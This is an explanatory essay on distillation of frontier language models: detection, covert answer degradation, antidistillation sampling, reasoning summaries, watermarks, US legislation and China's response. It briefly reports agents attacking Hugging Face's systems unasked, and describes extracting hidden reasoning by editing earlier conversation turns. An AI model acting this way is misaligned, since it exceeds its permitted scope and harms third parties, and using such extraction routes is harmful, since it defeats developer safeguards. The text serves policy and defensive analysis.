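Detection has found a lot of copying, as Anthropic's counts show, but often too late to prevent it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, yet counted 13 million exchanges in it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from the public reports that developers can probably recognise a campaign across many requests only in hindsight. They consider detecting such campaigns in real time the most promising direction for research.

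To detect distillation by comparing customers' requests, developers would have to keep those requests long enough to compare them. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is summarises a 186-page document. Anthropic says it wants to catch hacking and bioweapons work spread over many requests, but the same records would help it find copiers. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing would lose that privacy.

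### The false-alarm problem

Copiers are rare among a developer's customers, so even a good detector will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a developer has 1 million accounts and 1,000 of them are copying. Its detector catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It then flags 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers. The share of flagged accounts that really are copying is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 1{,}000}{0.95 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 999{,}000} = \frac{950}{10{,}940} \approx 8.7\%$$

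These numbers are invented, and real detectors may do better or worse. For even half of the flags in this example to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest account in a thousand.

A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, leaving about 900 copiers and 100 honest customers. But the mistakes are often related. An honest company that sends automated requests all night, for example, would probably be flagged by tests for both constant use and high volume. Links between accounts are better evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, so identifying one would have helped Anthropic find the others.

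The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. If it asks all 10,940 flagged account holders for more identification, most of the honest ones can clear themselves. A ban is worse, but the customer at least knows about it and can appeal. If the developer secretly makes its answers worse, 9,990 honest customers pay for a poorer service without knowing it, and the developer doesn't get the complaints that would have shown how often its detector was wrong.

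### Secretly altered answers

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Some of the methods that Help Net Security lists keep the answer correct but reach it by a different line of reasoning or vary the style. Others lower the answer's quality, by limiting how deeply the model reasons or by sending the suspect's requests to a less capable model without notice.

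Copiers are more likely than honest customers to notice when a developer gives worse answers as a countermeasure. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality tests to detect such countermeasures. A small firm that uses Claude to help maintain its accounting software probably doesn't test every answer against earlier ones, so it could use the worse answers for months.

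The agencies also recommend telling AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes. That would help evaluators the developer knows. But evaluations often involve thousands of similar prompts sent by a program, which looks a lot like distillation. A university group the developer doesn't know could test a deliberately weakened model and publish the results as if they described the normal one.

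Anthropic tried a hidden restriction of this kind in June 2026 and quickly abandoned it. Its system card for Fable 5 said that the model would identify requests "targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). WinBuzzer (2026) describes the restriction as a defence against suspected distillation, but the quoted wording could apply to anyone building an advanced language model. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised on 11 June and said that it would now visibly send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason.

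Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false alarms, and would let Anthropic release the model sooner. But honest users could not tell whether a poor answer came from the model's limits or from the safeguard. Three months later the agencies recommended sending suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them, which was almost exactly the approach Anthropic had given up.

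### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed a way to calculate which changes to the output of a developer's model (the teacher) would most harm a copier's model trained on it (the student). The method shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities towards tokens that would make the student worse, while still favouring tokens that were already likely. The developer doesn't know which model the copier is training, so it does the calculation with a model of its own, called the proxy.

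Training on a token changes the proxy's weights slightly, which may make the proxy better or worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. Measuring this directly would take a training step and a full test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher generates a token. Savani and colleagues avoid this by copying the proxy and shifting the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at the task. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to make the original worse at the task too.

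The estimated harm of each token is

$$\hat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$$

and the teacher draws its next token from

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left( \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T)}{\tau} + \lambda\, \hat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) \right)$$

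| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x*₁:ₜ | The prompt and the text written so far |
| *x*ₜ₊₁ | The next token |
| *p* | The probability a model gives to a token; the dot stands for every token in the vocabulary |
| *θ*_T, *θ*_P | The weights of the teacher and of the proxy |
| ℓ | The proxy's loss on the chosen task; a higher loss means worse performance |
| *g* | The gradient of that loss, the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest |
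| *ε* | The small size of the step in that direction |
| Δ̂ | The estimated harm to a student from training on a token |
| *τ* | The temperature, which sets how random the teacher's choices are |
| *λ* | The strength of the defence; at zero the teacher writes normally |
| *Z* | A number that makes the probabilities add up to one |

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If their harm estimates are −1 and +1 and *λ* is 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.36 and 0.64, so the more harmful token is now more likely. A token that the teacher considered almost impossible would remain very unlikely even with a harm estimate of +1.

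Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, using a seven-billion-parameter teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student was a three-billion-parameter Llama model and the proxy a Qwen model of the same size, so the defence worked even though the proxy came from a different family than the student. When the teacher was still 70% accurate, training on its traces made the student worse than it had been before. Raising the teacher's temperature to make its output more random had the same effect, but only after the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the loss of accuracy at about 40% for the student and 20% for the teacher.

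Few customers would accept that drop. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% relative loss would probably stop a developer from using the defence. Accuracy also understates the damage to the text. In one published example, from a teacher with about 71% accuracy, the trace for a question about a painter's sales begins with the word "fiber" repeated and an apology for being unable to help with painting charges. It then gives the correct answer, but anyone who read the reasoning would think the model was broken. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore proposes judging such defences by how fluent and usable the traces are, as well as by the teacher's accuracy.

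### What happens when the copier responds

The original test assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unedited answers. Libon and colleagues used the same models and mathematics problems but let the copier clean up the text before training. Cleaning alone made the traces useful again at every setting where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, although the student still did worse than with normal traces. When the copier could also send twice as many requests, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings.

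Honest customers would also send extra requests, because they'd have to retry questions the weakened teacher got wrong. At the stronger settings, a copier who retried only as often as an honest customer needed to could recover nearly all of the lost accuracy. A limit on requests strict enough to stop such a copier would therefore also stop honest customers from getting right answers.

Javaheri and colleagues at Oxford then tested what happens when the copier follows distillation with reinforcement learning, as the accused companies do. The three strengths of the defence they tried cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings performed almost as well as one trained on normal traces. They also did better than a student trained only with reinforcement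 learning, so the altered traces had still helped. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but mainly because it made the teacher so bad.

Newer methods try to do less harm to honest customers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace, which keeps it coherent and makes the changes harder for a copier to spot. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the teacher has produced it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, this reduced the student's accuracy to about 10%, close to random guessing, while the teacher's accuracy rose. That is a much better trade-off than antidistillation sampling offers, but Libon and colleagues point out that the tests of both methods assumed the same passive copier. Until someone repeats the tests with a copier who cleans the data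 and trains further, they are weak evidence of protection against a large laboratory.

### Summaries instead of reasoning

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already protect their models' reasoning by showing customers only a summary of it. Anthropic has extended this to the text Claude writes between tool calls. A smaller model replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic tested the summaries by fine-tuning models on transcripts from its own service. These models gained clearly less in agentic coding and hacking than they would have without the defence, though the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it.

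Reinforcement learning may undo much of that protection as well. Javaheri and colleagues used summaries and answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini to prepare substitute reasoning for a student model. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well as one trained on the two models' full reasoning traces. The researchers tested only mathematics and a student with three billion parameters, so the result may not hold for coding or for large models. But Anthropic measured its students immediately after distillation, so its encouraging results don't show how much protection would remain after further training.

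It would be hard to prevent distillation by putting less into the reasoning summaries, because a student model can also learn from the final answers. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and so does a rival training a student model to write proofs. Summaries still have some value, because they make copying harder and can keep passwords that appear in the reasoning from reaching other people.

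### Preserved thinking

Anthropic made a more specific change after copiers found a way to read the hidden reasoning itself. The Claude API returns reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which a customer's program sends back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user who edited the part of the conversation before a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

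The API now checks that the earlier messages, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions from the developer of an application) have not changed since Claude produced the block. If they have, it returns an error. The customer can choose to have the blocks removed instead, but Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning. The rule covers every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts. Copiers with older accounts can still use the method on those four.

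On some models, a thinking block now works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for banned copiers to continue saved conversations from a new account. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that from Fable 5.1 onwards, a block works only with the model that produced it or a newer one. Copiers therefore can't pass the reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards and ask that model to reveal it.

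This change forces honest programmers to rewrite software. Many applications shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders or change the available tools halfway through a conversation, and all of these can now cause errors. Removing the blocks avoids the errors but can make Claude write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits. It hasn't published figures on how much copying the change has prevented, and a copier can still learn just as much from summaries and answers.

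### The cost to outside researchers

Outside researchers read reasoning traces to find out why a model behaved as it did. DeepSeek shows full traces, so outsiders could tell that V4 Pro took a test scenario for fiction. If Claude or GPT reasoned the same way, outsiders would see it only if the summary of the trace included it, and they couldn't check whether the summary had left it out.

In the Oxford study, Javaheri and colleagues had to use a security weakness to extract full traces from Claude and GPT so they could compare them with the summaries. They reported the weakness to the companies. It no longer existed in Gemini by the time of the experiment, so they could not make the same comparison for Gemini.

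Developers have withdrawn other features that reveal how a model works. Many have restricted access to the probabilities of individual tokens, which help people extract information about the model. Anthropic no longer lets users of its newer models write the beginning of Claude's answer. Libon and colleagues found that this feature could help a copier defeat antidistillation sampling. Researchers also use both features to study models. The companies could give trusted researchers full traces under an agreement, but those researchers would then depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

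### Marks that reveal the teacher

A developer can also hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its model's text to help prove copying later. In a common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups at each position, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but the developer can use the key to count the favoured tokens. If half of all tokens are in the favoured group, an unmarked text of 1,000 tokens should contain about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. A count of 560 would be very unlikely by chance.

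A student trained on enough marked text may pick up the same preference. The developer could then look for the mark in a rival's released model without seeing the training data. This would be better evidence than what people have cited against DeepSeek, which is that its model used similar phrases and misidentified itself. But a student could also pick up the mark from ChatGPT answers posted on public forums, so finding it wouldn't rule out that source. A developer could reduce that doubt by marking its answers to suspicious accounts with a separate key, since those answers are less likely to appear elsewhere.

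A watermark in the model's text doesn't prevent copying, and a rival may be able to remove it. Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing the text often destroys such patterns. Honest customers lose at most a little quality, since the model sometimes chooses a slightly different word. The watermark would mainly provide evidence for a lawsuit, a ban or sanctions, but the rival may have published the weights before the developer can act.

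### Sharing what each company sees

Copiers spread their requests across several developers, cloud companies and resellers, so each sees only part of a campaign. If a network sent 50,000 requests a day to each of three developers, each might not notice alone, but by pooling their data they would see 150,000 requests a day from the same internet addresses. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies recommend that everyone do so. Useful indicators include internet addresses, web domains, request volumes and timing.

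In its February 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set out to develop shared norms and inform the design of safeguards without discouraging permitted distillation. In testimony published as *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's representative stressed the importance of keeping information channels open and for that reason declined to argue for particular policies. In an April 2026 memo, the White House also promised to share information about attacks and help companies coordinate, though a writer at Lawfare found these promises underwhelming.

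Anthropic says sharing information has helped it identify the company behind some of the campaigns. There is no public count of the accounts it has helped to close. Sharing could be especially useful against copiers who move to whichever developer has the weakest defences, as Zhipu did when Fable 5's safeguards hindered it, but only if that developer acts on the warning.

When developers share indicators of suspected distillation, a company that one of them wrongly flags could lose access to several developers' services at once, and might never learn where the accusation came from. The indicators also describe how people use a service, so sharing them somewhat reduces users' privacy. Developers could limit both problems by sharing their reasons for suspicion along with the address, and by checking the reasons they receive before acting.

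### Why the safeguards still stay behind

When these defences work, the rival gets fewer or worse answers, or has to spend more to use them. The defences can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Fable 5's filters on hacking requests are the best example so far, although they didn't stop Zhipu from releasing a model that could build exploits.

None of the defences trains the student to refuse dangerous requests. Savani and colleagues mention lost safety behaviour as one motive for their work, but their method makes the student worse at a task, such as mathematics, which doesn't make it more likely to refuse a question about nerve agents. In principle, a developer could instead use their formula to choose tokens that make a student better at refusing harmful requests. There appears to be no published test of this idea, and a rival's later training could undo the effect.

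## The US government's response and China's reply

American developers can make copying harder, but they can't make a rival add safeguards to its own model. A government can punish the copying, restrict the copier's supply of chips or limit who may use the copy. US officials proposed all three in 2026. Their main proposals focus on whether the American developer permitted the copying, and have little to do with whether the copied model refuses dangerous requests.

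### The White House memo

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo titled *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*. He wrote that foreign entities, mostly based in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. Defense One (2026) noted that he named no company.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists Kratsios's four commitments. The government would tell American companies what it knew about the campaigns, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the copiers accountable. The memo contains no penalty. The agencies' joint advisory in September partly fulfilled the commitment to share information.

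Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing little information about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust guidance allowed them to share. The Just Security article is by a member of the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that such sharing is lawful. The two agencies issued a similar statement about cybersecurity information in 2014.

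Kratsios also wrote, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The public evidence doesn't show that the removal is deliberate. A copied model can lose the original's refusals without anyone deciding to remove them, and a company that wants a model without refusals can build one without copying anybody. The better argument, which Kratsios didn't make in that passage, is that copying makes the model without safeguards more capable.

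In the same sentence he complained that copiers undo the mechanisms that keep American models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Neutrality and truth-seeking are the Trump administration's standards for the AI that federal agencies buy. Political slant and help with weapons are separate problems, and a company could fix either one without fixing the other.

The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that mainly concerns the military's use of AI but also orders protection for frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The memorandum treats the problem as theft by foreign adversaries.

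### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The main bill in Congress is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April with John Moolenaar as cosponsor. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43–0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

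As introduced, the bill targets "model extraction attacks", in which someone takes a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another AI model. To count as an attack, this must also involve getting round an access control, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid training on the output. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

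Under the third condition, an American company could change what the US government may punish by changing its terms of service. A Canadian hospital that used Grok's answers to train a tool for sorting referral letters would break SpaceXSI's business terms unless its order form allowed it. Read literally, the bill would make that an attack. If SpaceXSI prohibited only the training of competing models, as OpenAI does, the same conduct would no longer count as an attack.

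The bill's penalties apply only to foreigners. The bill names China and Russia as countries of concern, but it also counts any foreign organisation that carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", so a French startup could qualify. Its lists and sanctions would not apply to an American company such as xAI, which reportedly trained Grok on OpenAI's output, even if that training broke OpenAI's terms.

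One proposed penalty is addition to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The bill divides the decisions among several officials.

| Step | Who takes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Determine which foreign organisations have carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts | Secretary of State, with the agencies that oversee export policy | Within 180 days of the bill becoming law |
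| Report the findings to Congress | Secretary of Commerce | Within 210 days, then yearly for three years |
| Publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Secretary of State | No fixed date |
| Vote on Entity List additions | A committee of several departments, by majority | Within 210 days |
| Freeze property within American reach and ban dealings in it | The President, through the Secretary of State | At the President's discretion |

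The Entity List vote covers only attacks that take place after the government finishes its first assessment, so the campaigns that Anthropic has already reported would not trigger a vote. The President could still freeze the accused companies' property, and Commerce could still add them to the Entity List under its existing powers.

The bill also covers foreign suppliers of fraudulent accounts if they acted knowingly, but it exempts services that help people in China or Russia reach the open internet.

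The bill does not mention safeguards. Its opening findings concern national security, intellectual property and economic competitiveness. The government's assessment would have to cover the national security consequences of successful attacks, so officials could test whether copied models refuse dangerous requests, but they would not be required to. Like the developers' own terms, the bill would allow penalties for unauthorised copying even when the resulting model is safe, but not for authorised copying that adds no safeguards.

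Its supporters mostly don't claim otherwise. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, backs it because distillation lets Chinese companies get around chip controls. Hansen does make a safety argument, that slowing China gives American developers time to build their own models safely. That would help only if the developers used the time that way, and it doesn't address what the copied models will do.

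### Listings so far

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation. On 23 November the Commerce Department made its first additions to the list in more than a year, but those concerned chips. No listing for distillation appears to have followed by early December.

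Several of the accused companies have been added to the list or considered for it, for other reasons. Commerce added Zhipu in January 2025, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) attributes the panel's decision to DeepSeek's alleged help to China's military and intelligence services.

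The November additions included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Commerce cited a risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, but named no specific violation by Apex, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba called the decision a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

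Zhipu's record suggests that a listing does little to stop distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a listed company needs a licence for goods and technology covered by American export controls, and that Commerce refuses by default. But Zhipu could still buy Claude's answers through a reseller. Anthropic says Zhipu was still copying Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026, a year and a half after Commerce listed it.

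This is a single, imperfect case because Commerce hadn't listed Zhipu for copying, so Zhipu had no reason to expect relief if it stopped copying. The threat of a listing might have more influence on a company that still has something to lose, such as Moonshot.

### The committees' report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP published their joint report on 20 November. The report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and the chairmen compared this to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. The committees group their recommendations under five headings, one of which, "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", takes up about a page.

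Most of the 12 recommendations concern where Chinese models are used. The committees want to ban them from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek's technology.

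These bans would apply to a Chinese model whether or not it was distilled from another developer's model, and an American company could still use a distilled model outside government and infrastructure. The bans would protect an agency from a model that leaks its data or follows an intruder's instructions. They would not stop a criminal from using the same model against a bank, which is the danger the chairmen illustrate with the South Korean breaches.

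In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) finds the report's account of the risks vague. The committees warn of dangers that ordinary security evaluations might miss, but Uren says this is true of any AI system. He thinks their best idea is to build competitive American open-weight models. Demand for open models is large. In August 2026, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

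An American alternative might have better refusal training, as gpt-oss probably did, but users could remove that too. A stronger American open model would give people who misuse AI another capable system, and rivals could distil it with permission.

### China's position

Chinese officials and commentators defend distillation as a common technique and say the American measures are an attempt to hold China back. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai called the White House memo part of a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation", driven by American unease about China's open models. The Chinese government has also accused American companies of training on Chinese examples.

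The charge about motive has some basis, since H.R. 8283 lists economic competitiveness among its reasons. But the bill exempts training that the model's owner allows, so it isn't aimed at distillation as such.

A Chinese objection to the November listings would also apply to distillation. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, told the Global Times that Washington increasingly relies on presumed risks instead of proven violations. H.R. 8283 would let officials infer a company's purpose from patterns of traffic, and would bar the State Department from publishing an American developer's confidential evidence without the developer's consent. A Chinese company could therefore be publicly listed without knowing why. It might be able to challenge the decision in an American court, as Alibaba has done over a Pentagon list of companies said to support China's military. In October a federal judge ruled for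 Alibaba and blocked some of the restrictions.

Sanctions would probably bring countermeasures. On 22 June 2026, after the Pentagon added more companies to that list, China banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ten included two rare-earth companies, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. China therefore already has a penalty it can apply to named American companies, although that dispute was not about distillation. The administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests that it takes the risk of such retaliation seriously.

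### For and against penalties

The best argument for penalties is that a rival risks almost nothing by copying, since a banned copier keeps whatever it has already collected. Just Security argues that only the government can impose penalties large enough to change this. It also favours leaving sanctions to the President's discretion, so that he can offer to withhold them if a company stops copying.

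The bill could also improve the evidence. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular Chinese developer. A government assessment that draws on intelligence and several American companies' logs could show this better than one accuser's counts. The errors in the agencies' September advisory are a reason to publish the evidence along with the conclusions.

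The definition is a weak point because it sets no minimum size. It would cover the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who openly trained a model on o1's answers, if they lacked authorisation, as well as a company that collected millions of answers. A foreign university that sends thousands of similar prompts to evaluate a model could also be mistaken for a copier, though the definition wouldn't cover it unless it used the answers to train or improve another model. Officials could ignore small cases, but researchers abroad would have to trust them to do so.

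Penalties would also affect companies that never copied anything. Industry groups have complained about the burden on cloud providers, which would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed developer. Freezing a developer's property would go further and disrupt payments, hosting and licences. Anysphere, for example, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. If the President sanctioned Moonshot, Anysphere would need to know whether it could keep using and modifying a model it had already downloaded. Just Security recommends general licences and time to wind down existing arrangements, which would reduce the effect on users of open models but also the pressure on the developer.

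American penalties work best against companies that need something from abroad. Moonshot rents overseas computing power and Alibaba has a large international business, so both have much to lose. A developer that trains on Huawei chips and sells at home has less to lose. Penalizing one company also doesn't stop other Chinese developers from learning from the models it has already published.

### Fewer copies, or later ones

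The measure most likely to delay Chinese models targets computing power rather than distillation. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Data centres that were already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule also removes an older control on the export of model weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce.

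People familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to a year or more (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

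This is some of the first evidence that the companies' defences cause any delay, but it comes from one unnamed person. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and a model that size could easily have been delayed anyway. Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation would soon affect the updates between major releases, which depend on post-training (training done after the base model is finished). He said limits on computing power would have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. Zhipu credits all of GLM-5.3's gains, including its hacking ability, to post-training, so chip controls might delay GLM-5.5 and still leave Zhipu able to make its existing models better at hacking.

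Companies that distil rivals' models can also switch to other developers' models. A Reuters source said that Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use, according to a Russian summary, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation. If the report is right, better defences at two companies shifted some of the copying to two others. Government help with coordination, which Kratsios promised, could therefore have more effect than any one company's defences.

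H.R. 8283 would make copied models rarer only if companies stopped copying for fear of penalties and couldn't reach the same ability by other means. Otherwise, it would mostly change the legal status of models that would exist anyway. It could not recall published weights, and a company that gave up copying would be no more likely to train its models to refuse harmful requests. The chip rule could delay new Chinese flagship models, giving banks and software companies more time to fix their systems, but it would delay well-safeguarded models as much as unsafe ones.

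### A condition on the copied model

No American or Chinese official appears to have proposed allowing distillation if the copied model meets safety requirements. H.R. 8283 would allow a private version of this, because it exempts training that the owner authorises. Anthropic could sell a rival the right to train on Claude's answers on condition that the rival's model passed agreed safety tests. But the sale would help a competitor, and Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese companies.

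The government could attach such a condition to its penalties instead. Just Security raises the possibility of sparing Chinese developers from them if they end their campaigns and make "verifiable commitments", which could include submitting models to CAISI before release. The choice of test would matter a great deal, since GLM-5.2, for instance, could pass or fail depending on whether CAISI made openly malicious requests or simply asked for an exploit.

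Open weights are a harder problem because retraining can undo any refusals the tests found. A useful condition would have to cover either the release of the weights or the model's dangerous abilities. China's proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure comes closer to this than anything in H.R. 8283. The ban would apply whether or not the developer had copied an American model.

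## Whether copying defeats one developer's spending on safety

No government yet requires a copied model to have safeguards, so each developer decides how much to spend on safeguards for its own models. If a rival can copy a model and release it without the safeguards, that spending may achieve little. Anthropic is a useful case because it once promised to stop developing models it couldn't make safe enough. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, one day after it publicly accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude.

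### The promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the original 2023 version, Anthropic defined capability levels with matching safeguards and committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

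Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own because of a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet.

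In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards that future models would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

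Anthropic doesn't give distillation as a reason in either document. The timing alone is weak evidence of a connection, since a rewrite of this size must have taken much longer than a day.

The policy also doesn't cover this kind of copying. Anthropic recommends that developers show that people won't cause catastrophes through the developer's own products or stolen weights. A rival's model trained on answers bought from the developer's model is neither. Anthropic could therefore fully meet its own standard while people caused a catastrophe with a copy of Claude.

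Copying does affect the commitments that remain. Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival that caught up by copying would therefore end the obligation sooner. Version 3.4, from July 2026, kept an appendix of commitments about competitors.

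Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Those other models could in principle include a copy of Claude, so copying could make Claude look less dangerous by comparison. Anthropic would have to describe its competitors' capabilities and safeguards in its risk report, which its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve, but the policy does not exclude copies from the comparison.

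### The call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development across the industry. He gave two reasons. AI had started to speed up the work of building its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

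Distillation is among Amodei's conditions for slowing down, though it is not one of his two reasons for doing so. *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, criticises him for asking the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through chip controls, tighter security and a crackdown on distillation. The two demands are more compatible than the column suggests. Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. If copying shortens the lead, these countries have less room to slow down.

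Anthropic's CEO had already written in a July post that distillation could bring Chinese models to "within a few months of the US frontier" but not let them match or pass it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic CEO's Stark Warning About China*.

In November Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes Amodei's posts, reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic was still willing to delay a model after withdrawing its promise, but it measured the delay in weeks and kept a rival's progress in mind.

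### The argument against spending alone

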